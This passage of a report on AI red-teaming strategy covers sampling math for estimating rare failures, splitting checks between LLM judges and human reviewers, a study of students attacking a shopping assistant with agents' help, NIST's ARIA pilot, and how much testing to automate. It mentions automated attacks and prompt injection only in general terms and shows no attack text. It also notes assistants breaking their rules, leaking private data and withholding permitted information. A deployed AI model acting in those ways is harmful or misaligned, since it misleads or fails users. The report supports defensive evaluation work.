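Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes even more reading. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labels needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. To estimate a rate to within about a fifth of its true value, a team needs roughly 100 failures. That takes about 10,000 labels if 1% of outputs are failures and a million if 0.01% are.

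Such rare failures can still matter, because a service that sends a million replies a day would produce about ten harmful ones if one reply in 100,000 goes wrong. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes measuring them with importance sampling, which requires fewer replies. Researchers build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, and then weight each reply to correct for how much more likely the unsafe version was to write it than the original. The method still relies on an LLM judge to recognise harmful replies, so the judge's errors affect the estimate.

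### Where to check more heavily

A random sample of the unflagged outputs consists mostly of replies that nobody would dispute. A team can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the outputs into groups and checking some groups more heavily. The standard rule, called Neyman allocation, is:

checks in a group ∝ number of outputs in the group × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of the group's outputs that people would call failures. Groups get more checks if they are large or their outputs are hard to predict.

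Suppose a second judge reads the 19,500 unflagged outputs and flags 1,000 of them. The table shows two ways to divide 300 checks, based on invented failure rates.

| Second judge's verdict | Outputs | Real failures | Checks in a random sample | Checks under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 18,500 | 37 (0.2%) | about 285 | 220 |
| Failure | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | about 15 | 80 |

Under the rule, reviewers would expect to find about eight missed failures instead of two, which would give them more to learn from. The estimate of the total would also be more precise. A plain random sample would need more than 600 checks to match that precision.

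The team then has to weight the results, because each of the 80 checks represents 12.5 outputs and each of the 220 represents about 84. Without weights, dividing eight failures by 300 checks would give a miss rate of 2.7%, almost four times the true 0.7%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a similar procedure to validate its judges. The researchers sampled a fixed number of responses for each combination of setting and verdict, hid the verdicts from the raters, and applied weights afterwards.

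Dividing outputs by attack type makes sense when the judge is good at some types and poor at others. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this difference in reliability is one of the conditions for large savings. The shop could add extra checks on replies to garbled requests and to requests for misinformation, since judges have made many mistakes on both. If the judge is about equally reliable on every type, dividing the outputs this way helps little.

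Judge disagreement is a useful signal only if human labels for the disputed outputs are also hard to predict. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports one set of outputs in which people gave a positive label to only 77% of the group that the judge scored highest. A team that skipped that group because of its high scores would have missed a lot of variation in the human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can also make the same mistake, in which case they don't disagree. Every group therefore needs some human checks, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each group in advance.

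Severe failures justify more checks, even where the judge is no less accurate. If the shop considers a leaked customer address ten times as bad as a rude reply, it can do ten times as many checks on possible leaks, other things being equal. If only 200 outputs could contain a leak, people should probably read them all.

The rule depends on failure rates that the team doesn't yet know. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten outputs per group, with a small correction so that a group with no errors in the pilot still gets checks later. With this correction, ten clean outputs give an estimated failure rate of 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%, which is far above the true rate of 0.2% for the 18,500 outputs above. If the pilot also found one failure among ten disputed outputs, the team would send about 92% of its remaining checks to the larger group, almost the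 same share as in a random sample. When failures are rare, results from earlier tests are probably a better guide than a pilot this small.

### What human checks are worth and what testing costs

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how many outputs people should label when a cheaper judge labels all of them. Their formula gives the share that yields the most precise estimate of the failure rate for a given budget:

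share to label = √((judge's cost / person's cost) × E / (V − E))

For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share of outputs on which the judge and a person disagree. V is p × (1 − p), where p is the true failure rate.

Suppose a judge's verdict costs one cent and a person's costs a dollar, and the goal is to estimate the failure rate. If 20% of outputs are failures and the judge is wrong on 4% of outputs, people should label about 6% of them. If 2.5% are failures and the judge is wrong on 2%, people should label about 21%. If the failure rate is still 2.5% but the judge is wrong on 2.5%, it is no more accurate than a judge that never flags anything, so it doesn't help with the estimate and people should label everything.

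This formula is for measuring a failure rate. A team that mainly wants to find failures can still save a lot of time by reading what such a judge flags.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the judge is more reliable on some outputs than on others, the share of outputs that humans check should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected error. If the judge is wrong 16% of the time in one group and 1% of the time in another, humans should check four times as large a share of the first group.

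*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured the savings from such a mix, using GPT-5 in place of careful human reviewers. A much cheaper model scored every answer, and GPT-5 scored 5% of them. This ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. GPT-5 cost about 16 times as much as the cheaper model, and at that price, according to the paper's calculations, having it score about 17% of the answers would have given the most precise estimates for the money. If a human reviewer cost 100 times as much as the cheaper model and everything else stayed the same, the best share would fall to about 7%.

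Measured costs of finding vulnerabilities are harder to compare, because Wei and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues priced their automated attacks but not equivalent human work. Nasr and colleagues point out that programs often make far more attempts than people, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't make programs less efficient. They suggest comparing elapsed time or the number of successful attacks instead.

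The closest evidence comes from conventional computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) measured the cost of ARTEMIS, an agent that looked for flaws in a real network. One version cost $18.21 an hour and found about as many flaws as another that cost $59, so the choice of agent alone can triple the cost of a test. These hourly costs may not carry over to tests of AI systems.

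A team also has to decide how to divide the agents' budget between new requests and repeats of old ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats this as choosing which prompts to keep testing after a few tries have found nothing.

### A framework for assigning the work

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, September 2026) presents a framework that divides audit tasks into three categories. Agents do automated tasks without anyone reviewing each output. In augmented tasks, an agent proposes and a person decides. People do reserved tasks without an agent's help.

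| Task | Category |
|---|---|
| Think of attacks and choose which to send | Augmented |
| Read the replies and decide what to try next | Reserved |
| Decide whether the target failed | Augmented |
| Write a report | Augmented |
| Group the findings from many audits | Automated |
| Decide which findings matter | Reserved |

The researchers started from earlier studies of how ordinary users audit AI systems, then revised the division of tasks over four months in 15 sessions with three industry practitioners. All three had audited AI systems for online shopping, and the researchers built the first version for a shopping assistant.

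To test it, they had 71 students attack the assistant for 12 minutes with the agents' help and 12 minutes without. Most of the students had never done red teaming, and about half had the agents' help first. Their average success rate was 14.2% with help and 4.0% without. Each student also tried more kinds of attack with help, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5. But the students as a group covered every kind even without help, so the agents may be most useful to a team that can't recruit many testers.

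The rise in the success rate may be inflated. The students decided whether their own attacks had worked, and in the assisted session they first saw the verdict of an LLM judge, which flagged 275 of the 310 messages. They counted 51 successes, compared with about 14 if they had succeeded at the unassisted rate. The flags would explain the whole difference if they led the students to count as successes just one in seven of the flagged replies they would otherwise have counted as failures. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

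Some of the augmented tasks were nearly automated in practice. The students chose the same failure category as the judge for 96% of the flagged messages, and submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. One said that with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Counting these reports as human-reviewed when dividing a budget would overstate how much checking people did.

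The attack suggestions left more of the work to people. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, while six said they narrowed their ideas. An inexpensive precaution would be to have human testers search alone before they see the agents' suggestions or findings.

Four practitioners then tried the system and reviewed the students' findings in interviews of about an hour. One called the layout "very clear" but wanted to see success rates for each category up front. They also wanted to replay successful attacks after a fix and to know when the attack suggestions were last updated. One worried that generated prompts would "converge upon averages". Another said the job was now managing red-teaming agents. Testing the agents and repeating old attacks therefore need their own share of the budget.

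The practitioners disagreed about which findings to examine first. One started with the most severe, another with the most frequent, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy failures, even if they were rare. A team has to agree on its priorities before it can weight its checks by severity.

### Three kinds of test in one programme

NIST combined scripted tests, human attacks and ordinary use in a pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss television shows without revealing spoilers, plan meals that respected a user's diet, or give accurate travel advice. NIST chose these mild tasks as stand-ins for serious risks, so a spoiler, for instance, represents private or dangerous information.

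Model testing used a short script of fixed prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them as ordinary customers would. According to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), one engineer typically ran the scripts, while 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their impressions. The pilot used no LLM judges, and seven people annotated 508 conversations.

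NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. They run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of test gave the highest score for one of the applications. If the travel planner's developer had run only the script, it would have seen almost no risk.

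But these scores mix broken rules with complaints such as unnatural dialogue, and the three kinds of test didn't use all the same questions. Annotators did judge in all three whether the application had broken its rules. On that question, red teaming gave the highest score for the travel planner and the TV guide, model testing gave the highest for the meal planner, and field testing gave the highest for none. The TV guide's high field score came largely from dissatisfied users.

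Field testers may also have missed some failures. The typical user of the TV guide strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, although annotators gave the same field tests a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Someone who hasn't watched a show may not recognise a spoiler. The results may also differ because NIST counted withholding permitted information as a violation too. The annotators also had trouble judging whether rules had been broken. In their first round of answers, they chose "unable to determine" 111 times, "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times.

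The scores come without margins of error, and Greenberg and colleagues say the meal planner's highest scores rest on small samples. The pilot gives some support for using more than one kind of test, but it doesn't show how much to spend on each.

### How much to automate

The main argument for automating most of the testing is that a program can repeat thousands of attacks after every update, while people would have to start again each time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari argue in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) that testing has to be repeated whenever an application's structure changes, and that manual testing is too slow and costly for this. Automation also spares people from reading and inventing a lot of harmful material. GPT-Red's results on prompt injection show that agents are no longer weak attackers. If a program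 can also check whether an attack succeeded, for instance by looking at the refund ledger, people may have little to add to each attempt.

People are still needed to find failures that nobody has thought to specify. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". Some of those testers should come from outside the company. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that in-house testers tend to use the developer's categories of harm and overlook those that users might name. The public red-teaming exercise they helped organise with NIST's pilot enrolled 457 people and required no technical background.

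A follow-up event with some of the best performers found 139 new ways to break AI systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The results were reportedly withheld, so outsiders can't check how many distinct weaknesses that number represents or whether agents would have found them.

People and agents can also miss different things because they use different tools. In the network test, 80% of the professionals found a way to run their own code on a Windows machine through its graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, reported some lesser flaws and moved on, and found the serious one only when the researchers gave it hints. But ARTEMIS, working from the command line, found a flaw in an old server that the professionals all missed because modern browsers would not open the server's page.

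Human review can be inexpensive when the outputs are short. Suppose the shop can pay for 40 hours of human work. At a minute per reply, two people can each read the same 100 flagged and 300 unflagged replies in a combined 13 hours or so. That leaves about 27 hours for writing rules, settling disagreements and attacking the assistant by hand.

If each output is a long record of an agent's actions that takes ten minutes to read, one person would need 67 hours to read 400. The shop could instead check 60 unflagged records in ten hours. If all 60 were clean, the upper limit on missed failures would be 5% instead of 1%.

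The team can adjust the split as results come in. If its human testers keep finding kinds of failure the agents missed, the team should give them more of the next round's hours. If they find only what the agents have already reported, some of those hours would be better spent checking the judge.
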